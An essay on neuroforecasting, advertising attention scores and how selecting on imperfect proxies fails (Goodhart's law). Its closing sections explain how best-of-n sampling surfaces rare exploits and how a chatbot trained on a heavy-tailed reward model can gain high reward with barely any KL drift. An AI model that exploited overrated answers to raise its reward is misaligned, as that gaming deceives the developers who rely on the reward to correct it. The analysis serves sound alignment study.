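Neuroforecasting uses brain activity from a small group to forecast the behavior of a large population. Surprisingly, the brain activity of a few dozen people can reveal something about a market that their choices do not. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) offers a possible explanation, which divides a decision into stages. A product first provokes a quick emotional response, which involves the nucleus accumbens. The person then weighs the product against memories and circumstances, which involves the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the middle of the forehead, and finally makes a choice. The theory is that people are more alike in the early response than in the later stages.

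In their model, the utility U of an option to a person is the sum of two parts:

U = shared value + personal value

Suppose a firm averages the choices of 30 people. The shared part of those choices is the same for everyone, but the personal parts only partly cancel out, which leaves some noise. Averaging thousands of people would make that noise negligible. But if all 30 are students, their personal parts may be biased in the same direction, and recruiting more students won't correct that bias. A measurement that mostly reflects the shared part would reduce both problems.

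Genevsky and colleagues tested this with scans from two earlier studies. The first set came from *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017). In the scanner, 37 people saw 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and decided whether to fund each one, knowing that one randomly chosen decision would cost them real money. The analysis used data from 32 of them. For the new study, 2,956 people recruited online saw the same projects in pairs and picked the one they preferred from each pair.

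In the second set of scans, people watched 32 YouTube videos, which they could skip after the first few seconds. The researchers scanned 40 people and analyzed data from 33. Online, 992 people watched the first fifteen seconds of each video and said whether they would like to continue. In both experiments, the researchers used brain activity from only the first four seconds of each item.

The researchers also sorted the online participants by how closely their age, education and other characteristics matched those of the people in the scanner. The table shows R², the share of the variation in online preferences that each kind of laboratory data accounted for.

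| Online group | Laboratory choices | Brain activity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film projects, everyone | 0.099 | 0.252 | 0.311 |
| Film projects, most similar quarter | 0.194 | 0.209 | 0.356 |
| Film projects, least similar quarter | 0.076 | 0.231 | 0.273 |
| Videos, everyone | 0.005 | 0.216 | 0.227 |
| Videos, most similar quarter | 0.004 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Videos, least similar quarter | 0.036 | 0.226 | 0.272 |

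Activity in the nucleus accumbens was a significant predictor in every group. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex was not, although it did predict the scanned individuals' own choices. For the film projects, laboratory choices were informative about people similar to the participants but much less so about everyone else, as the theory predicts. Responses to the same items also varied less from person to person in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex.

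The videos support only part of this account. Laboratory choices didn't forecast online preferences in any group, even the most similar one, so the video results can't show that choices forecast worse when groups are less similar. The evidence that choices generalize badly while brain responses generalize well therefore comes mainly from the film projects.

The online "markets" are also very different from a shop. Online preferences correlated at only 0.12 with the film projects' actual results, and at 0.24 with actual viewing of the videos. Genevsky and colleagues suggest that differences in timing and in the tasks might explain this. Still, a measure that predicts the online panel's choices well could fail to predict results on Kickstarter.

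The researchers conclude that 20 to 25 people may be enough for such a study, which would help limit its cost. When they repeatedly drew smaller groups from their data, the typical result for the nucleus accumbens became significant at 14 people for the film projects and 23 for the videos. But each experiment had fewer than 40 projects or videos, which limits what it can show about the next one.

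### A pooled estimate

Small studies of a real but modest effect will give widely varying estimates, and the most impressive ones attract attention. Pooling the data should give a steadier estimate. In *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025) combined 16 fMRI datasets, covering 572 people, 739 messages and 21,688 message viewings. They call the study a mega-analysis because they reprocessed the raw data instead of combining published results. The messages included commercials, health campaigns, crowdfunding pages and videos. They measured success "at scale" by outcomes among people who had not been scanned, such as clicks, donations and view counts.

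More effective messages tended to produce more activity in brain regions involved in reward and in thinking about oneself or other people's minds. Brain activity also provided information about messages' success at scale that the scanned people's own reports did not. The researchers told Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a "common currency" for effective communication*, that the population-level effect was small, at about d = 0.22.

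The statistic d is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. Imagine dividing messages into two equal groups by how strongly the relevant brain regions respond to them. With d = 0.22, a randomly chosen message from the stronger group would outperform a randomly chosen one from the weaker group about 56 percent of the time, where a coin toss would give 50. It is roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.11, or a little over 1 percent of the variation in success. (Both conversions assume that success follows a bell curve in each group.)

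An advantage like that could be useful to a company that makes thousands of similar decisions cheaply, but it is worth very little to a company choosing between two commercials, especially if it has to pay for scans.

The right figure for a particular advertiser might be higher. The estimate combines outcomes for text, pictures and video with quite different aims, which adds noise. If it describes a single viewer's response, averaging over a few dozen viewers would also strengthen the relation. On the other hand, the datasets came from the coauthors' own laboratories, including those of Venkatraman, Genevsky and Knutson, so the analysis isn't an independent check on the whole field. Laboratories that had found nothing may also have been less likely to contribute.

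The researchers said that the size of the effect varied between kinds of message. They can't yet say why, partly because so few studies of persuasion have covered more than one domain, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*. Two studies of anti-smoking campaigns show how large the differences can be.

In *Functional Brain Imaging Predicts Public Health Campaign Success* (Falk and colleagues, 2015), 50 smokers viewed anti-smoking images in a scanner, and the researchers compared the smokers' responses with the results of a campaign of 400,000 emails. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, combined with the smokers' own ratings, predicted the campaign's results with an R² of up to 0.65. But the brain activity was predictive only for images that made a strong negative argument against smoking, not for neutral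 images with a similar composition.

The direction of the relationship can also change. *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* reports that brain patterns associated with negative emotion and vividness correlated with fewer clicks on a national campaign's banner advertisements. A campaign manager who picked banners for the strength of these responses would have favored the ones that drew fewer clicks.

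The mega-analysis also complicates the theory that early emotion generalizes best. As the theory predicts, activity in emotional regions was associated with success at scale but not with the scanned people's own evaluations. But activity in the regions for thinking about other people also forecast success at scale, and these regions include the medial prefrontal cortex, which was uninformative about the online markets in the two experiments by Genevsky and colleagues. Perhaps social thinking matters more for a message that people share than for a film they might fund alone. Genevsky and colleagues similarly suggest that markets for avoiding harm, such as insurance, might depend on a region involved in negative feelings. That is reasonable, but if each market has its own best region, researchers need to name that region before they see the data.

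### Shoppers and store managers

These studies measure success as clicks, donations, liking or sales, and a signal that predicts one may not predict another. For example, in *Neural signals of video advertisement liking*, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that early social and emotional responses predicted how much the wider population liked a commercial. Liking may help sales, but an advertiser would still have to show that it does.

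A study of groceries makes the difference between targets unusually clear. *Predicting Sales of New Consumer Packaged Products with fMRI*, by Varga, Tusche and colleagues, circulated in an early version in 2021 and appeared in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2026. The study followed 56 food and drink products for two years in a German retail chain of nearly 7,000 stores. In such a chain, the manager of each store decides whether to stock a new product, and then shoppers decide whether to buy it.

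To forecast both decisions, the researchers obtained prices and promotions from the chain and surveyed 1,451 customers who were representative of its shoppers. They also scanned 44 people as they looked at the products with their prices, and gave them money to spend on the products so that their choices were real purchases. The models then forecast how each product would do in its second year.

*Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that brain data gave the best forecasts of sales per store, improving on a model that used only market data by 18 percent. Brain data also predicted sales better than the survey, which had 33 times as many people, and better than the scanned people's own purchases. This would be expected if people's choices depend more on individual peculiarities than the brain responses before those choices do.

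The methods ranked differently when used to forecast the managers' decisions. The survey reduced forecasting errors by 11.3 percent compared with the market data alone, and the brain scans did poorly. The researchers think this is because the people in the scanner were acting as shoppers, while a manager has to think about shelf space and the store's priorities. It's less obvious why a survey of shoppers should be better at forecasting what managers decide. Managers may have a fair idea of what customers say they want, or both groups may favor familiar kinds of product.

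A proxy is therefore valid for a particular target, and even "sales" can be too vague a target. A manufacturer's total sales through the chain equal the number of stores that stock the product times the average sales per store. A drink that sells 200 bottles a year in each of 1,000 stores sells fewer bottles overall than one that sells 100 in each of 5,000. A manufacturer that chose between them using only brain scans might well pick the first.

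The 18 percent is a relative improvement, so it doesn't show how accurate the forecasts became. If it is a reduction in error, like the figure for the survey, a model that had typically missed by 100 units would now miss by 82. Varga reports in *Do fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers* that the scans helped most with more innovative products, with which retailers have less experience. The paper also weighs the gain against the cost of collecting the data. This comparison is more useful than a p-value because a company could spend the same money on a larger survey or a trial in a few stores.

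The study is larger than most of its kind, but 56 products is still a small sample for comparing several sources of data, and all of them came from one chain in one country. The sales result deserves to be taken seriously, though it would be more convincing if another team found a similar figure with another retailer.

### Cheaper instruments

The best evidence so far comes from fMRI, which few companies use. Evidence for the industry's usual instruments is more limited. In the EEG study of *Shark Tank* pitches, Yun and colleagues found that frontal asymmetry, averaged over each pitch, correlated at 0.66 with the money raised. The viewers' own predictions about whether the entrepreneur would get a deal correlated at 0.46. With only 14 pitches, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.20 to 0.88, so the data can't establish that asymmetry predicted funding better than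 the viewers did.

Asymmetry also did badly in the reliability tests, so chance could plausibly explain the result. Intersubject correlation, which did best in those tests, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the money raised.

The boldest claim for a cheap instrument comes from Merritt and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that they could identify hit songs with 97 percent accuracy from listeners' physiological responses. They played 24 recent songs to 33 people wearing heart-rate sensors. A streaming service had chosen the songs and classified 13 as hits, each with more than 700,000 streams, and 11 as flops.

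A commercial platform from Immersion Neuroscience converted the heart data into a score called "immersion", which is supposed to combine attention and emotional resonance. This interpretation requires a chain of reverse inferences, from heart rate to the activity of nerves in the head, then to the effects of dopamine and oxytocin, and then to a mental state. Paul Zak, the senior author, lists the company as one of his affiliations, although the paper declares no commercial relationship that might be a conflict of interest.

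Hits averaged slightly higher scores than flops, 4.17 against 4.10. The researchers combined this score with a second one, "retreat", which adds up the moments of lowest immersion. A standard statistical model using both scores correctly classified 69 percent of hits and 62 percent of flops, or about 16 of the 24 songs. Calling every song a hit would have classified 13 correctly.

Machine-learning methods need far more than 24 examples, so the researchers used software to generate 10,000 synthetic ones that followed the same statistical patterns as the real songs. They trained a combination of models on half of these and tested it on the other half, which produced the figure of 97 percent.

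This procedure can't show how well the system would do with a new song. The 10,000 examples contain no information beyond the original 24, and there are more than 400 of them for each real song, so a random split puts near-copies of the same songs in both halves. The combined model gave almost all its weight to k-nearest neighbors, which classifies an example using the most similar examples in its training data, in this case the closest three. For a test example made from a hit, those three will often be other examples made from that hit. The method can then classify it correctly by matching it to the same song, without having learned anything about what makes songs popular.

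Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, because information about the test gets into the training. The remedy is to set aside some real songs first, generate synthetic examples from the remaining songs only, train the model on those, and test it on the songs set aside.

Researchers at Princeton University corrected the error using Merritt and colleagues' released data, and accuracy fell to little better than random. They also showed that the synthetic data, whose two halves contained essentially the same songs, could yield 100 percent accuracy.

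Merritt and colleagues had run two checks, but neither could have exposed the problem. Their model classified 23 of the 24 original songs correctly, but they had made the training data from those same songs. They also redid the split ten different ways, which repeated the leak each time. They acknowledge in their discussion that they had no outside songs to test and that the model "might have overfitted the data". The abstract has no such warning, and *Scientific American* and Axios both covered the claim.

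Heartbeats may still contain some information about hits. The small difference in immersion might be real, but 24 songs are too few to tell. The reanalysis does remove the evidence for the 97 percent figure, and a music company would need a test on new songs before paying for the method. The Princeton researchers point out that other scientists made the same mistake when predicting premature births, and that various kinds of leakage have affected hundreds of papers in more than a dozen fields.

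### Material made for other purposes

The hit-song paper failed because it did not test its forecasts on new songs. Even a proper test on new songs would not show what happens when musicians start writing songs to produce good sensor readings. The commercials that Venkatraman and colleagues tested had already aired in national campaigns. The film projects came from Kickstarter, the videos from YouTube and the groceries from a retailer's shelves. Their makers wanted customers, funding or viewers, and any increase in ventral striatum activity was a side effect.

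Ordinary commercials may activate the ventral striatum mostly by making the product look appealing. A commercial recut to raise that response might use something like Turner's sirens instead.

Some findings come closer to testing what happens when people deliberately design for a brain response. Genevsky and colleagues note that requests for small loans attract more funding when they include a photograph of a happy face, which can also increase activity in the nucleus accumbens, and they suggest that such features could be used to influence behavior. But requests with cheerful photographs may also be better written, so adding one to a bad request might achieve less. Hang-Yee Chan, who co-led the mega-analysis, cites stronger evidence in the Annenberg School's account. Making health messages more personally relevant has engaged reward regions and also increased healthy behavior. But those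 researchers started from an idea about what persuades people, rather than searching through messages for the highest brain response.

Scholz, Chan and Falk told Dolan that a major goal is to design messages to activate the reward and social systems and run experiments "to see if they become more effective".

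## Attention scores in advertising

Advertisers already spend money based on one bodily response, where people look, though they mostly use predictions of it. An attention score is a vendor's number for how much notice an advertisement or a placement gets. A placement is the slot an advertisement fills, such as a banner halfway down a news article or the break before a video.

Attention scores grew partly out of dissatisfaction with an older measure, viewability. A display advertisement on a web page counts as viewable once at least half of its pixels have been on screen for one second, and a video needs two seconds. IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) describe viewability as an opportunity to see an advertisement, and attention as whether a person saw or heard it and how deeply they engaged with it. The IAB (Interactive Advertising Bureau) is a trade group for online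 media and advertising. The MRC (Media Rating Council) is a nonprofit that sets standards for audience measurement and audits companies' compliance.

### From a news page to a number

Take a banner halfway down a news article that people read on their phones. Lumen's *From what could be seen to what is seen* explains how the company, which tracks the gaze of a panel of volunteers, would score it. Suppose the banner reaches a screen 1,000 times (1,000 "impressions"). Many readers scroll past quickly, so it is viewable only 700 times. People look at it 300 times, where a look means that their eyes rest on it at least once. They look for 1.2 seconds on average, adding separate glances together. The score is then:

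attentive seconds per 1,000 impressions = share of impressions looked at × average seconds of looking × 1,000

For this banner, that is 0.3 × 1.2 × 1,000, or 360 seconds. If the 1,000 impressions cost $3.60, the advertiser pays $10 per thousand seconds of attention. The advertising platform Eskimi includes the cost per thousand seconds of attention among its standard metrics.

But nobody tracks the eyes of ordinary readers, so the 300 looks are an estimate. Lumen uses its panel to train a model that predicts whether a reader is looking at an advertisement. The model's inputs include how much of the advertisement is in view and for how long, how much of the screen it fills, how fast the reader is scrolling and how many other advertisements are competing with it. It makes a new prediction for every tenth of a second of exposure. On Teads, an advertising platform that uses the model, an impression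 counts as viewed if the model estimates that the reader's eyes rested on the advertisement for at least a tenth of a second.

The score for our banner is therefore a prediction of how long the article's readers look at it, made without measuring any of them, and looking time is itself a proxy for sales. A publisher could raise the score by changing the page in ways the model associates with looking, even if readers spent no more time looking at the banner.

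Multiplying the two figures also hides a difference that some advertisers care about. A banner that 90 people look at for four seconds each would also score 360. A company that wants many people to recognize its name would probably prefer the 300 short looks, while one with a complicated offer might prefer the 90 long ones.

Other vendors use different inputs. Oracle based its older Moat Video Score on how much of a video people could see and hear and how much of the screen it filled. Adelaide, which rates placements from 0 to 100, estimates the chance that someone notices an advertisement, not how long they look. Papadopoulos writes in *How We Use Data at Adelaide* that the company trains its models on other firms' eye-tracking data, descriptions of placements, and outcomes ranging from brand awareness to purchases. Some of the descriptions are detailed readings from code on the page, while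 others are as crude as a podcast's genre.

Gaze is a weak proxy, so training on outcomes is sensible. A placement that people stare at without buying anything should get a lower rating than it would from gaze alone. But Adelaide gives each placement a single rating regardless of the advertiser's goal, so the rating can only reflect what tends to work across many advertisers.

### Twelve vendors and 32 advertisements

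In 2022 the ARF, whose NeuroStandards trial had exposed similar problems a decade earlier, began a three-phase validation of attention measurement. Phase 1 mapped the methods of 29 vendors. Half used eye tracking, 46 percent asked people which advertisements they remembered and 42 percent used facial coding. The ARF (2023) reported that most vendors defined attention in terms that suited their own tools. Almost all collected data from people at some stage, but some used models to predict attention to advertisements that no one had yet seen.

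For Phase 2, 12 vendors scored the same 32 advertisements. According to *Different Attention Measurement Tools Produce Significantly Different Results, finds ARF Study* (Cross-Kovoor, 2024), the ARF converted their scores into ratings from 1 to 5 so that it could compare them. The ARF's report presented the ratings of four advertisements. Each received every rating from 1 to 4 at least once, and two also received a 5.

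That is a wide spread. If 12 vendors had picked ratings at random, about two in three advertisements would have received all five ratings. But the range is a crude test of agreement, because an advertisement could receive every rating from 1 to 4 even if nine of the 12 vendors gave it the same one.

Vendors that used surveys rated the advertisements similarly, as did those that combined eye tracking with facial coding, but scores from vendors that used eye tracking alone showed little correlation with one another. Vendors usually explain such disagreement, as they did after the 2011 trial, by saying that they measure different things under the same name. That is plausible when one company uses a questionnaire and another an electrode, but less so when they all record where people look. They may have calculated their scores differently, for instance from total viewing time or the share of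 people who looked, but a buyer who sees only the score can't tell.

The ARF also compared the scores with how successful the advertisers said each advertisement had been, and found "little to no correlation". Advertisers' own reports are a weak measure of success. One company may call a campaign successful because sales rose, and another because people remembered the slogan. Sales also depend on price, distribution and budget, and marketers have reasons to speak well of their own campaigns. These problems would weaken the correlation even if the attention scores were accurate. With only 32 advertisements, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest one.

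Some accounts of the results were more positive. MediaPost's *Are Attention Metrics On A Path To Becoming Advertising Currency?* called the vendors "generally congruent" and said that each method produced a consistent pattern of results. The ARF (2024) emphasized that the surveys and the combined methods were consistent, and suggested that attention might yet turn out to correlate with sales.

Some advertisers say they have already found such a correlation. Rachel Mervis, who worked at Nestlé and Kimberly-Clark, says that studies at both companies linked attention to higher sales. Her account appears without figures in CIMM and IAB's *Attention Measurement Playbook for Marketers* (2025), which draws on interviews with nearly 40 people, many of them vendors. (CIMM is the Coalition for Innovative Media Measurement, a subsidiary of the ARF.)

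Attention has to matter to some extent, since an advertisement that nobody notices can't persuade anyone. A score might identify the advertisements that people ignore and still be useless for ranking the rest. Phase 2 doesn't rule out that possibility, but it gives advertisers little reason to use attention scores to choose between two decent commercials.

### Four live campaigns

Phase 3 moved from individual advertisements to the places where they run. The ARF (2026) followed four national campaigns across television, online video, social media and display advertising, and published the results in June 2026. Eight vendors took part, with up to seven measuring each campaign. The ARF compared their scores with brand lift, the increase a campaign produces in measures such as recall or awareness.

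When comparing whole channels, the vendors agreed that television and online video consistently got more attention than social media and display advertising. MediaVillage's *How To Measure Attention*, an article by Adelaide, argues that when independent vendors reach the same answer by different methods, they have probably found something real about the medium.

That would be a strong argument if the methods were fully independent. But MediaPost's *No Attention, No Outcomes* describes a talk in which Paul Donato, the ARF's chief research officer, said the methods likely agree because most of them use some measure of time, directly or indirectly. A television commercial usually stays on screen longer than an ad in a scrolling feed, so vendors that all count time would rank television higher even if time were a poor guide to how much people took in.

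Vendors agreed less about platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, and about placements within a platform, such as the main feed and stories. Each vendor's results were internally consistent but often conflicted with those of its rivals. ARF's *Key Takeaways* (2026) adds that social media scores fell within a narrow band. This probably explains some of the disagreement, because a small difference in method can reorder placements with similar scores.

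Channels with higher attention didn't always produce the greatest brand lift. Channels with lower attention sometimes produced worthwhile gains in recall or awareness when the advertiser bought enough impressions.

This evidence against attention scores is weaker than it may seem, because the advertisers decided how much to spend on each channel, and four campaigns are too few to separate the effect of attention from the effect of spending. A fairer test would randomly split a campaign into two parts with equal budgets, then buy placements using attention scores for one part and in the usual way for the other. CIMM and IAB recommend running such tests with 10 to 20 percent of a campaign's budget before a company relies on the scores more widely.

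Tracy Adams, who led the ARF study, suggested that whether an advertisement gets any attention may matter more than how much it gets. If she is right, moving an advertisement from a slot that people ignore to one that they notice will help, but moving it to one where they stare may add nothing more. Advertisers should then use the scores to avoid the worst placements and choose among the rest by other criteria, such as price.

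### Choosing between placements

A media planner divides a budget between television and social media perhaps a few times in a campaign. Software that buys online advertising chooses between individual placements continually, and can use a predicted attention score to reject a placement before bidding. Most of the optimization therefore happens between individual placements, where Phase 3 found that vendors disagree. If two companies with identical advertisements hired different vendors, one could move money from the feed to stories while the other did the reverse, and both would see their attention scores rise.

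The ARF advises marketers to use judgment when applying the scores to very detailed decisions. That is good advice for a person comparing a dozen websites but hard to follow in automated buying, which is useful largely because no one has to consider each purchase.

There is also less evidence about the placements with the highest scores. In 2025 Adelaide asked the consultancy MediaSense to audit its rating. The Media Leader's *Adelaide’s Attention Unit ‘follows data science best practice’, according to audit* reports that the audit found higher ratings reliably went with better awareness, recall and intention to buy. But MediaSense did not verify the data that Adelaide supplied or review the source code, and its sample contained few placements with very low or very high ratings. A buyer who keeps moving money toward the highest-rated placements will end up relying on a part of the scale where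 the audit had the least data.

An attention score can fall because an advertisement worked. In the guidelines' example, someone clicks on an advertisement and goes to the advertiser's website, as the advertiser wanted, so the advertisement stops accumulating attention on the page they left. Software that maximized time-based attention without counting clicks separately could come to favor placements where people look for longer and click less.

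IAB and MRC say in their guidelines that companies should not use attention alone to measure a campaign's outcomes. They ask users to check whether extra attention to a particular advertisement brings diminishing benefits or even does harm. They also say that buyers who judge a website by attention to its advertisements should consider attention to the surrounding content. Adelaide, Lumen and other vendors belonged to the IAB task force that developed the guidelines. These vendors would gain if advertisers treated attention as an outcome, which makes the warning more credible.

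### Scores as a condition of sale

Buyers use the scores widely despite these warnings. The ARF reported in March 2026 that 64 percent of media planners at advertising agencies used attention metrics frequently or constantly. Phil Jackson of Haleon, a consumer health company, told CIMM and IAB that his company had found it was spending tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars on placements that scored below its minimums, and that it could move this money to higher-scoring ones.

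In *Welcome to the AU Ecosystem*, Adelaide invites publishers to win new customers by joining a network of companies that have adopted its rating, and promises advertisers access to publishers with products based on the rating.

This gives publishers a reason to design pages for the score. A publisher could remove competing advertisements from around our banner, which would raise its predicted attention and probably help the advertiser too. Or it could fix the banner to the bottom of the screen so that it stayed in view as people scrolled, which would greatly increase viewable time, one of the inputs to Lumen's model. Readers might look at the banner more at first, then learn to ignore it. The model would keep predicting the extra looks until someone collected new gaze data from similar pages.

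The guidelines tell vendors to check their models against fresh data at least once a year. This should eventually catch the problem, but a publisher can redesign a page in much less than a year. The guidelines also warn that optimizing for attention may affect people's experience of the page. A fixed banner could annoy readers even if it sold more of the product.

There is little evidence on how often publishers have done this, so the case for expecting it rests mainly on incentives. The closest precedent is viewability, which also began as a way to describe an impression and became a condition of payment. Under some deals, advertisers pay for a banner impression only if at least half of the banner's pixels are on screen for a full second. Lumen calls this threshold "a bit arbitrary" and says that it has little connection with actual viewing. People sometimes look at an advertisement with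 only 49 percent of its pixels on screen, and they ignore many that are fully visible. A seller paid on this basis has an incentive to meet the threshold, but no direct incentive to make anyone look at the advertisement.

CIMM and IAB warn that treating attention scores as a pass-or-fail filter would repeat mistakes the industry made with viewability. A strict cutoff can rule out placements that would have worked well for a particular audience or purpose. This is evidence of buyers relying too heavily on a weak proxy, which is a different problem from sellers gaming it.

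A model that uses many inputs should be harder to game than a rule that at least half of an ad's pixels be visible for one second, especially if the vendor keeps checking the model against people's gaze. But the seller still controls several of the inputs, including the ad's size, position and time on screen.

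## What selection does to an imperfect measure

Picking whatever scored highest can mislead a firm even when nobody tries to game the score. The amount of harm depends on how the proxy relates to the target, and some relationships are more dangerous than a weak correlation.

### The highest of many scores

Suppose a firm scores n advertisements and airs the one with the highest score. Express each advertisement's score and sales as standard deviations above or below average, and assume that the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation r. An advertisement's expected sales are then r times its score, so for the winner:

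expected sales = r × Eₙ

Here Eₙ is the average highest value among n random draws from a bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

The pooled brain-scan estimate of r is about 0.11. With a proxy that weak, the top-scoring advertisement's expected sales are 0.17 standard deviations above average if the firm tests ten advertisements, 0.36 if it tests 1,000 and 0.53 if it tests a million. The firm would do slightly better than with a million tests, at 0.56, by measuring the actual sales of two advertisements and keeping the better one. The top scorer of ten would sell worse than an average advertisement about 43 percent of the time, and the top scorer of a million about 30 percent.

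The winner's score greatly exaggerates its merits. If the score is sales plus independent noise, sales account for r² of the winner's lead, or about 1.2 percent here, and luck accounts for the rest.

Still, apart from the cost of testing, a longer search never hurts in this model, because the target rises with the proxy, however slowly. The target can fall only if the model is wrong in some way.

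### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can break the relationship between a proxy and its target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure occurs in the model above, where selecting for a high score also selects for noise. An advertisement may win because its thirty volunteers happened to be in a good mood. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes this as the easiest kind of failure to beat, using Bayes' rule. A firm that knows r can multiply the winner's score by it to get an unbiased forecast. The firm would still choose the same advertisement, because multiplying every score by r doesn't change their order.

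Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches scores so high that the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary commercials, livelier ones may sell better, but a commercial livelier than any the firm has tested may exhaust viewers. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the firm has used a simplified rule, such as a straight line, that is accurate only over the range it has observed. In the other, the actual relationship changes beyond some point. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

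Causal failure requires someone to intervene. Suppose that a product's appeal both arouses viewers and increases sales, so that arousal predicts sales without causing them. An editor who adds a siren raises arousal but not sales, because the siren doesn't make the product more appealing.

In adversarial failure, someone with different goals exploits the measure. For example, an agency might want to show off its favorite director and know that its client will choose the most arousing cut. It can put the director's best work into the most arousing cuts, so that the client's choice serves the agency. The client can also create the problem by paying a bonus for high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a supposed episode in colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

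These failures often occur together, but it is useful in practice to distinguish choosing advertisements from editing them. Regressional and extremal failure can arise when a firm only chooses among finished advertisements, while causal failure arises when it starts editing them. Most tests of biometric forecasts don't examine what happens after editing.

### A strong proxy that fails

A toy case shows how extremal failure can ruin even an excellent proxy. Let x be an advertisement's intensity, meaning its volume, pace and drama. Sensors measure x perfectly, and the firm uses it as the proxy. Let the advertisement's value to the firm be:

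value = 2x − x²

Value rises with intensity until x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2, and is negative beyond that, where the advertisement drives customers away.

Now suppose the firm's candidates follow a bell curve with an average intensity of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Nearly all of them lie below the peak, so intensity and value rise together, with a correlation of 0.94. Few measures in marketing have a correlation that high. The table compares this proxy with the earlier weak one. The last two columns give the winner's expected target value, in standard deviations from the average candidate.

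| Candidates | Winner's proxy score | Weak proxy (r = 0.11), straight line | Strong proxy (r = 0.94), curved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.53 | −0.77 |

The strong proxy is far better when there are ten candidates, but with a million the firm would be better off choosing at random. The firm could not have learned this from an ordinary validation study, because a correlation depends mostly on typical cases and the damage occurs among extremely rare ones.

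The firm can only choose an advertisement that is among its candidates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing the best of n answers from an AI model can likewise only return something the model could already produce, so finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and how many answers are drawn. If one cut in 10,000 has a siren in it, a search through ten cuts will include one about 0.1 percent of the time, and a search through 10,000 will include one 63 percent of the time.

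### Heavy tails

The distribution of the measurement error matters too. Errors that follow a bell curve have light tails, so very large ones almost never happen. A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often. Formally, the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows.

Suppose an EEG electrode occasionally comes loose and records an enormous spike. If the firm tests enough advertisements, the highest-scoring one will be one whose viewer had a loose electrode. The choice is then effectively random, so the chosen advertisement's expected sales fall back to the average.

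El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyze a firm or developer that picks the option with the best measured score out of n, assuming that the target has a maximum possible value and that the measurement error is independent of the target. As n grows, the target value of the chosen option keeps rising toward that maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, levels off if they have somewhat heavier, exponential tails, and eventually returns to the average if they have heavy tails.

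Selection can give worse results if some candidates have larger errors than others. Gui and colleagues prove that if the errors vary most for bad candidates, a long enough search can do worse than random choice, even when the errors follow a bell curve. This seems quite plausible for advertising. A bland commercial probably gets a similar score from every group of volunteers, whereas a crude, shocking one may score very low with one group and extremely high with another. With enough commercials to choose from, a shocking one will tend to get the highest score.

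Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a rough formula for when this happens. They study answers that are either right or wrong, but the formula works equally well for good and bad advertisements. If both groups' scores follow bell curves, the highest bad score catches up with the highest good one at about:

n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

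Suppose good advertisements score one point higher on average than bad ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the bad ones have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about seven if it is 1.5. A firm would therefore need to know the spread of its scores very well to say how many candidates it could safely search.

### A penalty that may not protect

AI developers usually add a safeguard when they train a chatbot on a reward model. They subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the chatbot's behavior drifts from that of the starting model. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

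KL = Σ P(x) × log[P(x) ÷ Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer x, and Q(x) is the probability that the starting model does. The reward model learned from answers much like the starting model's, so it should be fairly accurate as long as the trained model's answers stay close to those.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while barely drifting from the starting model and without becoming more useful.

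To see why, suppose the starting model has probability 1/t² of giving an answer that the reward model overrates by more than t points. Suppose the trained chatbot gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about ten points to its average reward, whatever the value of t. The drift is roughly (10/t) × log(10t), which is about 0.09 for t = 1,000 and less than 0.0002 for t = 1,000,000. The chatbot can therefore keep the ten points with almost no penalty by giving answers that are rarer and more overrated.

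With bell-curve errors, this strategy instead requires a larger KL divergence. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, shifting the whole curve up by ten points takes a KL divergence of 50. Getting the same average gain by giving answers overrated by 100 points a tenth of the time takes about 500. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded target, relaxing the KL penalty makes the target rise without limit.

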